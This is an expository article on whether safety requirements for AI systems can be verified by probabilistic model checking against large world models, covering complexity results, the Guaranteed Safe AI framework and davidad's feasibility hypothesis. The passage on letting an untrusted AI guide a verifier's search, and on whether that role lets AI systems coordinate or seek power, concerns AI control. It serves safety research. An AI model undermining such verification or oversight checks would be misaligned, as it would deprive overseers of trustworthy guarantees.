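# Can Safety Properties Be Checked Against Large Stochastic World Models? The Computational Cost of Verification

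## The checking problem and the claim that it can be solved at scale

Verifying the safety of an AI system against a world model means showing by computation that the system will break a stated safety requirement with at most a stated probability. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world changes in response to the system's actions, including the role of chance. Probabilistic model checking, the branch of computer science that deals with such questions, computes from the model the probability that a formally stated property holds. Whether the world model is accurate and whether the requirement captures what people want are separate questions. Even with both settled, the calculation could be too large for any computer.

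Some researchers want decisions about deploying powerful AI to depend on calculations of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. Their alternative requires a verifier that can finish using a practical amount of computation.

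### Models, policies and open choices

The usual mathematical model of a world with both chance and choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. For each action available in a state, these probabilities add up to one. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one available action in each state, so the system moves by chance alone.

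A policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its action in each situation. Fixing the policy removes the AI's choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain. If the policy depends only on the current state, the number of states stays the same. A policy with memory increases the number of states, because its actions also depend on earlier events and the memory has to become part of the state. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026) treats the extreme case, in which the policy may depend on everything that has happened so far and the chain has one state for every possible history.

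The example here is an industrial site with n machines. On any day, each machine is working, degraded, failed or under repair, and a state of the site lists the condition of every machine. Each day an AI policy decides which machines the repair crews should take out of service. A state is unsafe if too few machines are running. Wear is random, and the model includes probabilities for it. There may be no data to justify a probability for how hard the operators will drive the machines. In that case, the modeller can represent the load as a choice between "normal" and "heavy" with no probability attached.

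Computer scientists call such an open choice nondeterminism, which is different from randomness. A guarantee must hold however the open choices are made because, as Bao and colleagues explain, they may belong to a component whose behaviour is unknown or adversarial. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way, since no one can model people both legibly and accurately. The world model may contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then has to validate the requirement for every behaviour in the set. The modeller doesn't need a theory of human conduct, but a policy can fail the check because of behaviour that nobody would ever display.

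In a small example from Bao and colleagues, whether a system meets a requirement depends on a choice left open to the user. The system has two kinds of failure. If the user picks the first action, each kind occurs with probability 0.005; if the user picks the second, the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.001. The total chance of failure is 1% either way. Suppose the system runs twice under the same choice, and the requirement limits the probability that both runs end in the same kind of failure. That probability is 0.00005 under the first action and 0.000082 under the second. A limit of 0.00006 is therefore met under the first action but not the second, so the system as a whole does not meet it.

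### The question in formal terms

The reachability probability is the probability that the system ever enters a given set of states, here the unsafe ones. The horizon is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold. A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice still open in the model. Write M for the world model, π for the AI's policy, B for the unsafe states, H for the horizon, σ for a scheduler and p for the threshold. The question is then whether

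max over all σ of Pr( M under π and σ enters B within H steps ) ≤ p.

A simplified version of the site has a single machine that either works or fails, with a daily failure probability of 0.001 under normal load and 0.003 under heavy load. Over 100 days, the probability of a failure is 1 − 0.999^100, about 9.5%, if the load is always normal, and 1 − 0.997^100, about 26%, if it is always heavy. A requirement that this probability be at most 15% is therefore violated, although it would hold if the operators always kept the load normal. Even under normal load, the probability rises to 63% over 1,000 days and to 100% with no time limit.

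A guarantee thus means little unless it specifies its time horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. A shorter horizon also leaves less to verify.

The worst scheduler is obvious for one machine but may not be for the full site, where heavy load might do the most harm on days when the repair crews are busy elsewhere. Chatterjee and colleagues note that for reachability without a time limit, it is enough to consider schedulers that make one fixed choice in each state. With two load levels and a million states, that still leaves 2 to the power of a million schedulers, a number with about 300,000 digits. Any usable method has to find or bound the maximum without trying every scheduler.

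### Exact values, sound bounds and estimates

A computer might return three kinds of answer, and each justifies a different conclusion. The case of one machine under heavy load is simple enough to show all three.

The exact value is 25.95%, to two decimal places. It settles the question for every threshold, apart from rounding.

A sound bound is a number proved to lie on the safe side of the true probability under the model. One such bound takes almost no computation here, because the chance of a failure over 100 days cannot exceed the sum of the 100 daily chances, which is 30%. If the threshold is 30% or more, this bound proves that the requirement holds, and the exact value isn't needed. If the threshold is 28%, the requirement still holds, but this bound is too loose to prove it. Much of verification consists of finding bounds that take little computation but are tight enough for the threshold.

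A statistical estimate comes from simulated runs. If 248 of 1,000 runs under heavy load end in a failure, the estimate is 24.8%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is about 22.1% to 27.5%. This interval happens to contain the true value, but about one in twenty such intervals would not, and the output doesn't show which ones. Someone also had to choose the load for the simulation. Bao and colleagues object that even when statistical methods estimate the whole set of attainable failure probabilities, the estimated set need not contain the true one, so a proof that the estimate is safe does not carry over to the system.

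A model checker can also report a wrong number even when its method is sound on paper. Chatterjee and colleagues list four causes: ordinary bugs, unintentionally unsound algorithms, floating-point rounding errors, and faults in outside software such as commercial solvers. For a requirement with a threshold of one in ten thousand, a small numerical error can turn a violation into a pass.

### How the model outgrows the computer

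Each of the n machines has four possible conditions, so the site has 4^n joint states. The last column below shows the space needed to store one eight-byte number, such as a failure probability, for each state.

| Machines | Joint states | Storage at one number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | 8.4 megabytes |
| 15 | 1.1 billion | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 terabytes |
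| 40 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.7 trillion terabytes |

The transitions take even more space to store. If all machines can change on the same day, and each either stays as it is or moves to one other condition, every state of the ten-machine site has 1,024 possible successors. The complete list of transitions for one load level and one repair decision has about a billion entries.

Yet an engineer could describe the forty-machine site in a few pages, with one variable per machine, the rules by which each machine wears, fails and returns from repair, and the rule for assigning crews. This is a succinct model, meaning one given by variables and rules or by a program. An explicit model lists every state and transition. Both can describe the same MDP, but adding a machine lengthens the succinct model by a paragraph and quadruples the number of states in the explicit one. This exponential growth is called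 state-space explosion. Any realistic world model would be succinct, because an explicit one would be too long to write down. The amount of computation a method needs looks very different depending on whether it is measured against the size of the succinct model or the explicit one.

For now, the example assumes that the machines differ in age and position, so an analyst can't simply count how many are in each condition, which would leave only 12,341 cases for forty machines. The machines also compete for the same repair crews under a policy that depends on all of them, so the analyst can't study each one alone and multiply the results.

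### What a verifier would have to deliver

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes the effects of the AI's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In their formal definition, the world model assigns to each state and action a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next, so it can represent open choices and imprecisely known probabilities. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number.

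The bound on reaching an unsafe state is about the simplest specification of this type. Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, gives a more demanding example. It requires a probability below one in ten thousand that an AI controller harms someone who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. Checking this means following two copies of the world through the same random events, one with the AI acting and one without. Each state is then a pair of worlds, which can square the number of states, so the ten-machine site would go from a million states to a trillion.

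The same document explains why ordinary evaluations do not answer the question. An evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite set of prompts and estimates how often they are unsafe. Any problem it finds is real, but if it finds none, users may still discover a prompting strategy outside the set that produces unsafe answers. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%.

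Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possibilities between these extremes by placing verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, which progress from ad hoc trials to standardised sets to templates filled in at random. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which an automated tool keeps adjusting its inputs in search of a failure, without access to the system's internal states at level 4 and with it at level 5. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran for ever. This guarantee is weak, because no one knows how much the search has covered when a decision is due.

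Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin at level 8. A level 8 verifier comes with a formula for how much of the state space it has covered after a given time, so an operator who stops it knows how much is left. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. This includes proofs that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for humans to read, understand and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient where there is a formal proof, since people then need to understand only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

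Their definition of a guaranteed safe system extends below the top of this scale to include estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. A system could therefore meet the definition with a level 6 verifier and still lack what they call a strong guarantee. The hard computational question concerns level 9, and to a lesser degree level 8.

### The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis

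The most explicit claim that such verification can work at the scale of advanced AI predates the framework. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed training AI policies against a formal world model and deploying them only after a formal check. He later marked the post as largely outdated and referred readers to his plan for the programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), AI still searches for proofs and a small trusted program checks them.

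One of the hypotheses the post rests on, the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, is that it could become feasible to train policies by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) such that a formally verified, symbolic model-checking algorithm can establish high-confidence bounds on their performance, relative to the world model and the safety requirements. Powerful AI systems would guide the algorithm's search with heuristics (educated guesses), which "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". The algorithm would also be "infra-Bayesian", which here means that it works with sets of probability distributions and guarantees a result for the worst member of the set. The hypothesis also requires all this to happen soon enough that a coalition large enough to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

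Dalrymple's claim covers policies that developers have trained so that the check succeeds, not arbitrary ones. The developers may discard many policies that are safe but too hard to verify. In the discussion under the post, he writes that if the checker proves a property, the property is true of the actual neural network, although the phrase "high-confidence bounds" might suggest a statistical claim. He adds that humans would understand the verified program that checks the proof, though they might not understand the policy or the proof itself. These statements put the ambition at level 9.

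The clause about cost and correctness describes a real class of algorithms. Branch and bound, which Dalrymple names as an example, works on the machine site roughly as follows:

1. Take all the starting conditions and load patterns that the guarantee must cover, and compute a crude upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from any of them.
2. If the bound is at most p, stop, because the requirement holds for the whole set.
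3. Otherwise split the set in two, for instance by whether machine 7 starts out degraded, and treat each part in the same way.

The heuristic enters only in the third step, where it proposes the split. A good split yields parts with much tighter bounds and may save an enormous amount of work. A bad or even malicious one yields parts that are no easier to check than the whole, and nothing limits how long the procedure then runs without an answer. It cannot produce a false "safe", because each part still has to pass the test in the second step, which runs in ordinary verified code. An untrusted AI could therefore propose the splits, which is the difficult part of the job. For the same reason, davidad thinks this role would give AI systems little opportunity to coordinate with one another or seek power, if they wanted to.

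The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the model. It is the claim that people could train a world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that is also "fully understood by a collection of humans" in the way that existing science is. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. The engineers of the forty-machine site may understand every rule in their model and have excellent data for every probability, but they would still have to check a model with 1.2 × 10^24 states. Conversely, a model with a hundred states is easy to check but may leave out whatever goes wrong in practice.

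Dalrymple considered all his hypotheses plausible. He also expected that if one of them turned out to be false, this would become apparent before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. For model checking, such a failure would mean that the verifier runs out of time or memory, or returns a bound too loose to meet the threshold.

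## How hard the problem is in theory

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. A method that handles each state of the forty-machine site once is therefore fast relative to the length of the explicit model, but takes time exponential in the length of the succinct one.

Suppose a plant has n valves, each either free or stuck, and an engineer has written down a logical condition under which the plant is unsafe, such as "valve 1 or valve 2 is stuck, and valve 3 is free". Questions about this condition illustrate most of the classes that matter for verification:

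- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, such as whether one particular setting of the valves is unsafe.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right hint, such as whether any setting is unsafe (the hint is the setting).
- #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many of the 2^n settings are unsafe.
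- PP contains the matching majority questions, such as whether more than half of the settings are unsafe.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, list the classes of yes-or-no problems as P, NP, PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME, with each contained in the next. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most of the field believes the same is true of problems complete for NP, PP or PSPACE, but this has not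 been proved.

### Explicit models

When every state is written out, reachability is an easy problem. For a Markov chain, let x(s) be the probability of ever entering an unsafe state from state s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For every other state,

x(s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) · x(s′).

The probabilities of eventually reaching a failed state satisfy a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For example, suppose a machine can be working, degraded, failed or safely retired. Each day, a working machine stays working with probability 0.8, degrades with probability 0.1 and retires with probability 0.1. A degraded machine fails with probability 0.2, and the crew restores it to working order with probability 0.8. If x(s) is the probability that a machine in state s eventually fails, then x(working) = 0.8 x(working) + 0.1 x(degraded)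 and x(degraded) = 0.2 + 0.8 x(working). The solution is 1/6 for a working machine and 1/3 for a degraded one.

Now leave the load on a degraded machine open, and suppose that heavy load raises its daily chance of failure to 0.5. The second equation gives way to two inequalities, one for each load:

x(degraded) ≥ 0.2 + 0.8 x(working) and x(degraded) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 x(working).

The first equation also becomes an inequality, and the task is to find the smallest non-negative values that satisfy all three. This type of optimisation problem is called a linear programme. The answer is 1/3 for a working machine and 2/3 for a degraded one, which are the failure probabilities under permanently heavy load. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) cites as a standard result that linear programming finds both the highest and the lowest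 reachability probability of an explicit MDP in polynomial time. Because the calculation doesn't try schedulers one by one, the 2 to the power of a million schedulers of a site with a million states do not by themselves make the problem intractable.

Limiting the scheduler makes the explicit problem harder. Littman and colleagues show that if the scheduler has to follow a rule much smaller than the model, deciding whether any such rule exceeds the threshold is NP-complete. A small rule has to make the same choice in many states, so the best choice in one state depends on what it does in the others, and the linear programme no longer applies.

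### Requirements about the order of events

An engineer may want a system to do more than avoid certain states. For example, whenever machine 3 fails, machine 4 may have to keep running until machine 3 is back. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these requirements by combining statements about single states with operators such as "next" and "until". Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, determined how much computation LTL formulas add to verification. They asked whether a system satisfies a formula with probability 1, under the worst scheduler if the model has open choices.

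The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run of the system and tracks which requirements are still unmet. The checker then analyses the model and the automaton as one system. A formula of length n can require an automaton with exponentially many states in n, and this automaton may guess what will happen later, for instance that machine 3 will never fail again. Such guesses interfere with the calculation of probabilities, because whether they are right depends on random events that have not happened yet. Removing them can make the automaton exponentially larger again, since the new automaton has to follow many combinations of guesses at once.

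For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoid the second exponential. They simplify the formula and alter the chain step by step until no temporal operators remain. Their method takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. For MDPs, their method takes time quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and they prove that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME). If a formula of length n produced an automaton with exactly 2^(2^n) states, the automaton would have 256 states for a formula of length 3 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for one of length 6.

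In practice this matters less than it seems to, because programs tend to be long and specifications short, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis point out. It does matter for elaborate requirements. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reports that tools which remove the guesses in the standard way may fail on long formulas. Weaker logics require less computation, but checking them can still be hard. In *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013), a restricted temporal logic still leads to an EXPTIME-complete problem on MDPs. The logic PCTL, which attaches a probability threshold to each "until", is much easier to check. Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe (2012) cite the result that checking a PCTL formula against a Markov chain takes polynomial time. Bounded reachability, the requirement in the machine example, is a very short PCTL formula,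 so the difficulty of checking it has to come from the model.

### Succinct models

Littman and colleagues study planning, in which an agent looks for actions that reach a goal with a high enough probability. Their results apply to safety if the unsafe states are treated as the goal. Evaluating a plan then means computing the failure probability of a fixed policy. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists means deciding whether some scheduler raises the failure probability above p. If one does, the system violates the requirement. Swapping "yes" and "no" to ask whether the system meets the requirement leaves the complexity class unchanged for P, PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME.

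With a fixed policy, no open choices and a polynomial horizon, the problem is PP-complete for succinct models. A horizon is polynomial if its number of steps is comparable to the length of the model's description or a modest power of that length, as the site's 100 days are. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) gives a short proof that is easy to adapt to the valves. On the first day, each of the n valves sticks with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On the second day, the plant enters an unsafe state if the engineer's condition holds. The failure probability is then the number of unsafe settings divided by 2^n. Asking whether it exceeds 1/2 means asking whether most settings are unsafe, which is the majority question that defines PP. If the condition is "valve 1 or valve 2 is stuck, and valve 3 is free",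 three of the eight settings are unsafe and the probability is 3/8. With 300 valves and an intricate condition, no known method avoids exponential work in every case.

Without a time limit, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Littman and colleagues prove its hardness by building a computer inside the model:

1. Take any program that runs in m bits of memory, where m is polynomial in the length of its input. Its configuration (the contents of the memory and the current position in the program) fits into roughly m bits, so there are about 2^m configurations.
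2. Write a succinct model with one variable for each of these bits and a rule that turns each configuration into the next. A single step of a computer follows simple fixed rules, so the description stays polynomial in m.
3. Declare a configuration unsafe if the program has just answered "yes".

The model enters an unsafe state with probability 1 if the program answers "yes" and with probability 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that could check every succinct model quickly could therefore answer every question in PSPACE quickly. The construction contains no randomness or open choices, so the problem is hard even without them.

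A model with 80 bits of state has as many configurations as the forty-machine site has states. A program that counts through all of them before it answers would need about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. A person who recognises the program as a counter knows the outcome at once, but nobody has a shortcut that works for every program. The problem is no harder than PSPACE, because the memory needed to check an explicit Markov chain grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which is m for a chain with 2^m states.

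The problem is harder still when the model leaves choices open for a scheduler to make. Littman and colleagues cite Littman (1997) for the results that deciding whether some scheduler exceeds the threshold is PSPACE-complete for a polynomial horizon and EXPTIME-complete for an unlimited one. Exponential time is enough for the unlimited-horizon problem, since a verifier can write out the whole explicit model and solve the linear programme in that time. Because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time in the worst case, even if P equals NP or PSPACE.

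Littman and colleagues set these unrestricted schedulers aside, arguing that a planner can't use a plan too long to write down. A verifier still has to consider them, because heavy load may arrive on exactly the worst days even though nobody wrote down a rule that put it there. The problem gets easier if the modeller has good reason to believe that the open choices follow some compact rule. For a polynomial horizon, the search for a harmful rule is then in NP^PP, the class of problems that a computer can solve by guessing an answer and testing it with a PP computation. With explicit models, by contrast, limiting the scheduler made the problem harder.

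A single number in the input can also produce exponentially many states. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies models in which every transition has a cost, and considers whether the total stays within a budget with a given probability. Even if the model lists all its conditions explicitly, the checker must also track the total cost so far. A 20-digit budget fits on one line but allows up to 10^20 running totals.

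If the model has no cycles, the budget question is PP-complete for Markov chains and PSPACE-complete for MDPs. With cycles, it is EXPTIME-complete for MDPs. For Markov chains with cycles, Haase and Kiefer show that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications outputs a positive number. The number of digits in that output may be exponential in the size of the circuit.

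The running time of the direct method is polynomial in the budget's value, but not in its number of digits. A repair budget of five million euros, counted in thousands, therefore multiplies the number of states by only about 5,000. Rounding each cost up to the next thousand keeps the bound on the probability of an overrun sound, but makes it less precise.

### Hidden states and unknown probabilities

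The schedulers considered so far know the exact state of every machine. This assumption is safe, because the worst scheduler with full knowledge does at least as much harm as any scheduler with less. But it can be far too pessimistic, because the scheduler may put heavy load on exactly the machines with invisible cracks, which no operator could identify. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) removes this advantage by letting the scheduler's choices depend only on signals such as sensor readings.

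If the AI policy has limited memory and every other choice is fixed, hidden states don't make verification harder, because the policy and the world together form a Markov chain and the earlier classifications apply. Hidden states make the problem harder when the task is to find the best or worst behaviour among all those that the signals permit, because the choice may then depend on the whole history of signals. For explicit POMDPs with a polynomial horizon, this problem is PSPACE-complete (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis 1987, cited by Littman and colleagues). For succinct ones it is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable even for explicit models, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

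The problem is also hard when several people each see only part of the site. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that coordinating two or more such decision-makers over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Limiting memory makes hidden states much more manageable. Littman and colleagues find that searching for a policy of limited size in an explicit POMDP is NP-complete, even with an infinite horizon. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves the same for deciding whether such policies can bring the probability of reaching a target arbitrarily close to 1.

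Unknown probabilities pose a separate problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and its probability q of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of heads followed by tails is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. An interval MDP lets each transition probability vary separately within an interval, so it allows 0.6 for heads on the first toss and 0.6 for tails on the second, which gives a maximum of 0.36. This is a sound upper bound, but no single coin can produce it. Junges and colleagues study parametric models, which avoid this problem by using the same unknown q wherever the same coin appears. For the machine site, q could be an uncertain failure rate shared by all machines of one make.

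This extra precision makes the problem harder. Junges and colleagues show that, even for explicit Markov chains, deciding whether some parameter values make the reachability probability at least p is complete for the class ETR (existential theory of the reals). This makes it as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root, which puts it between NP and PSPACE. They also prove that deciding whether the probability can be strictly above p is NP-hard. The number of parameters matters more than the number of states. For any fixed number of parameters, the problem is in P for Markov chains and in NP for MDPs, so a large model with two uncertain failure rates is a much better candidate for verification than a small one with two hundred.

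The table lists these classifications. "Reachability" means deciding whether the probability of entering an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, assuming the worst-case scheduler if the model is an MDP.

| Model | Property | Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Markov chain | Reachability | Polynomial or unlimited | In P |
| Explicit MDP | Reachability | Polynomial or unlimited | P-complete |
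| Explicit Markov chain | LTL formula with probability 1 | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| Explicit MDP | LTL formula with probability 1 under every scheduler | Unlimited | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Markov chain with costs | Staying within a budget | Limited (no cycles) | PP-complete |
| Markov chain with costs | Staying within a budget | Unlimited | In PSPACE, PosSLP-hard |
| MDP with costs | Staying within a budget under some scheduler | Limited (no cycles) | PSPACE-complete |
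| MDP with costs | Staying within a budget under some scheduler | Unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
| Succinct Markov chain | Reachability | Polynomial | PP-complete |
| Succinct Markov chain | Reachability | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| Succinct MDP | Reachability | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Succinct MDP | Reachability | Unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
| Explicit POMDP | Reachability, choices based on signals only | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
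| Succinct POMDP | Reachability, choices based on signals only | Polynomial | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Explicit or succinct POMDP | Reachability, choices based on signals only | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Explicit Markov chain with unknown parameters | Some parameter values give a probability of at least p | Unlimited | ETR-complete |

### How far approximation helps

Safety decisions rarely need an exact answer, so an approximate one might be enough. Whether an approximate answer is easier to compute than an exact one depends on the kind of error the decision can tolerate. An additive error of 0.01 means the answer is within one percentage point of the true value. A relative error of 10% means the answer differs from the true value by at most a tenth of that value, however small it is.

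Simulation easily gives an additive approximation for a succinct Markov chain with a polynomial horizon. The time per run depends on the model's description, not on the number of states, and the number of runs depends only on the error and confidence the user wants. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes approximate probabilistic model checking as polynomial in the size of a succinct representation. If the load on the forty-machine site is always normal and the repair policy is fixed, simulation can give a good estimate for 100 days despite the site's 1.2 × 10^24 states.

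This doesn't contradict PP-completeness. With 300 valves, the majority question can depend on whether the failure probability is exactly 1/2 or larger by 2^−300, and no feasible number of runs can detect a difference that small. The difficulty doesn't arise when the system meets or violates the requirement by a clear margin, although the runs then give a statistical estimate and not a sound bound.

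If only one of the 2^300 valve settings is unsafe, however, the failure probability is about 5 × 10^−91, which is too small for simulation to detect. Deciding whether the probability is zero means deciding whether any unsafe setting exists. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem, so testing for zero is NP-hard. Relative approximation is also NP-hard, because an answer within 10% of the true probability is zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Checking a threshold of one in ten thousand is less demanding, but it still requires an additive error well below one in ten thousand. Checking that something can never happen requires testing for zero, so it is NP-hard.

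Nondeterminism makes even approximation hard. When a scheduler sets the valves instead of chance, the highest failure probability is 1 if some setting is unsafe and 0 if none is, so any estimate with an error below one half settles the satisfiability problem. Simulating one scheduler takes no more computation than before, but finding the worst one is NP-hard. Littman and colleagues note that simulation does not lower the known worst-case complexity of probabilistic planning. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove in *Probabilistic Debate Systems* that close approximation is as hard as exact calculation for certain PSPACE-hard functions.

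A long horizon has a similar effect even when the model has no open choices. In the model that imitates a computer, the probability is again either 0 or 1, so a rough estimate would be enough to solve a PSPACE-complete problem. Simulation fails because a single run may last for 2^m steps. Limiting how long an AI system operates before its next verification, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, avoids such long horizons.

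### What worst-case hardness means for a particular model

A hardness result covers all the models that can be written in a given format. If the relevant conjecture holds, the result implies that every fast algorithm must fail on some of these models, but not that any particular model is difficult. For example, the general problem would be just as hard if the forty machines were interchangeable, but the verifier would have to consider only the 12,341 cases mentioned earlier. A site with a thousand such machines would have about 168 million cases, because the number of cases grows roughly with the cube of the number of machines.

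Published experiments give some reason for optimism. Haase and Kiefer mention earlier work on budget questions in which a method that takes exponential time in the worst case gave satisfying experimental results. *An Efficient Synthesis Algorithm for Parametric Markov Chains Against Linear Time Properties* (2016) describes an implementation that handles some real-world systems, even though the problem combines unknown parameters with LTL. Littman and colleagues saw early signs that random PP problems behave much like random NP problems, and hoped that heuristics that work well for NP would carry over. This evidence shows that the worst case can be avoided, but not how often, because random problems and the systems researchers choose as test cases may not resemble a world model for advanced AI.

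An AI system that works among other computers acts in a world that contains programs, and a world model that reproduced them faithfully would also contain the hard cases that come from putting a computer inside the model. That construction looks artificial for a site full of pumps and motors. The modeller can replace a program with an open choice over everything it might do, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for human behaviour. This may remove many variables, but the resulting bound may be too loose to use.

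Hardness for arbitrary policies doesn't refute davidad's feasibility hypothesis, which concerns only policies trained to be checkable. A developer might choose a repair policy that keeps the site within a small and regular set of conditions and verify only that set. But in the PSPACE-hardness proof the model offers a single action, so every policy is the same and training can't make verification easier. Developers can avoid complexity that the policy creates, and sometimes choose a policy that stays away from complex conditions, but they can't avoid complexity in parts of the world that the policy doesn't affect. If the policy contains a neural network, analysing the network is also a hard problem.

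The theory rules out a verifier that always gives the right answer in polynomial time for every succinct world model with open choices and no time limit. Using a powerful AI system to run the search doesn't change this, because the AI system is also an algorithm. It could, though, be far better than people at finding a symmetry, a useful split or an invariant where one exists.

The result does not apply to a verifier that may sometimes answer "don't know", or to one that returns a sound but loose bound, such as the 30% for one machine under heavy load. Every model has such a bound, since 100% is always sound. Complexity classes don't determine how tight a bound a verifier can compute for a given model with the available resources, so finding out requires building verifiers and running them.

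## Computing probabilities state by state, and how far current tools reach

Programs called probabilistic model checkers carry out these calculations. PRISM and Storm are general-purpose model checkers, and mcsta can also keep a large model on disk. The basic method works on an explicit model, so if the user supplies a succinct one, the program first has to expand it. The method has three steps:

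1. Build the reachable states. The program starts from the initial state, applies the model's rules to find every possible next state, and repeats this until it finds nothing new.
2. Find the states whose probability is 0 or 1. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so the program can do it by searching the graph of states without any arithmetic.
3. Calculate the probabilities of the remaining states by value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming.

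The second step saves work and also removes an ambiguity. If a retired machine stays retired forever, its equation is x(retired) = x(retired), which every number satisfies. The graph search shows that the machine can never fail again, so the program sets x(retired) to 0.

### Value iteration and its alternatives

Value iteration starts with x₀(s) = 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. It then recalculates the value of every other state from the values of its possible successors:

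xₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′).

Take a machine with three states: working, failed and retired. Under normal load, a working machine fails with probability 0.1 each day, retires with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps working. Heavy load raises the probability of failure to 0.2 and leaves the probability of retirement unchanged. The update for the working state is then

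xₖ₊₁ = max( 0.1 + 0.7xₖ, 0.2 + 0.6xₖ ).

The first four rounds give 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and 0.4352, and heavy load produces the larger number each time. The values approach 0.5, the probability that the machine eventually fails under the worst scheduler.

After k rounds, the value equals the highest probability of failure within k days, apart from rounding errors. A requirement with a horizon of 100 days therefore takes 100 rounds. If there is no horizon, the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, and the program needs a rule for stopping once the values are close enough to their limit.

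Policy iteration avoids this decision. It fixes one scheduler, solves the resulting linear equations, and then switches to another action wherever that would improve the result. If the load is always normal, the equation x = 0.1 + 0.7x gives 1/3. With that value, a day of heavy load would give 0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0.4, so the program switches to heavy load. The new equation gives 1/2, and no further switch increases it, so the calculation ends. The answer is exact if the program uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. Linear programming can also give exact answers. However, *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports that exact methods are usually much slower and scale less well to large models.

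### Why stopping too early gives wrong answers

For many years, model checkers stopped value iteration when the values barely changed between rounds, typically when no value had changed by more than a millionth of itself. As Budde and colleagues explain, this does not guarantee that the values are within a millionth of the truth. The changes can also be small when the calculation is progressing slowly and is still far from finished.

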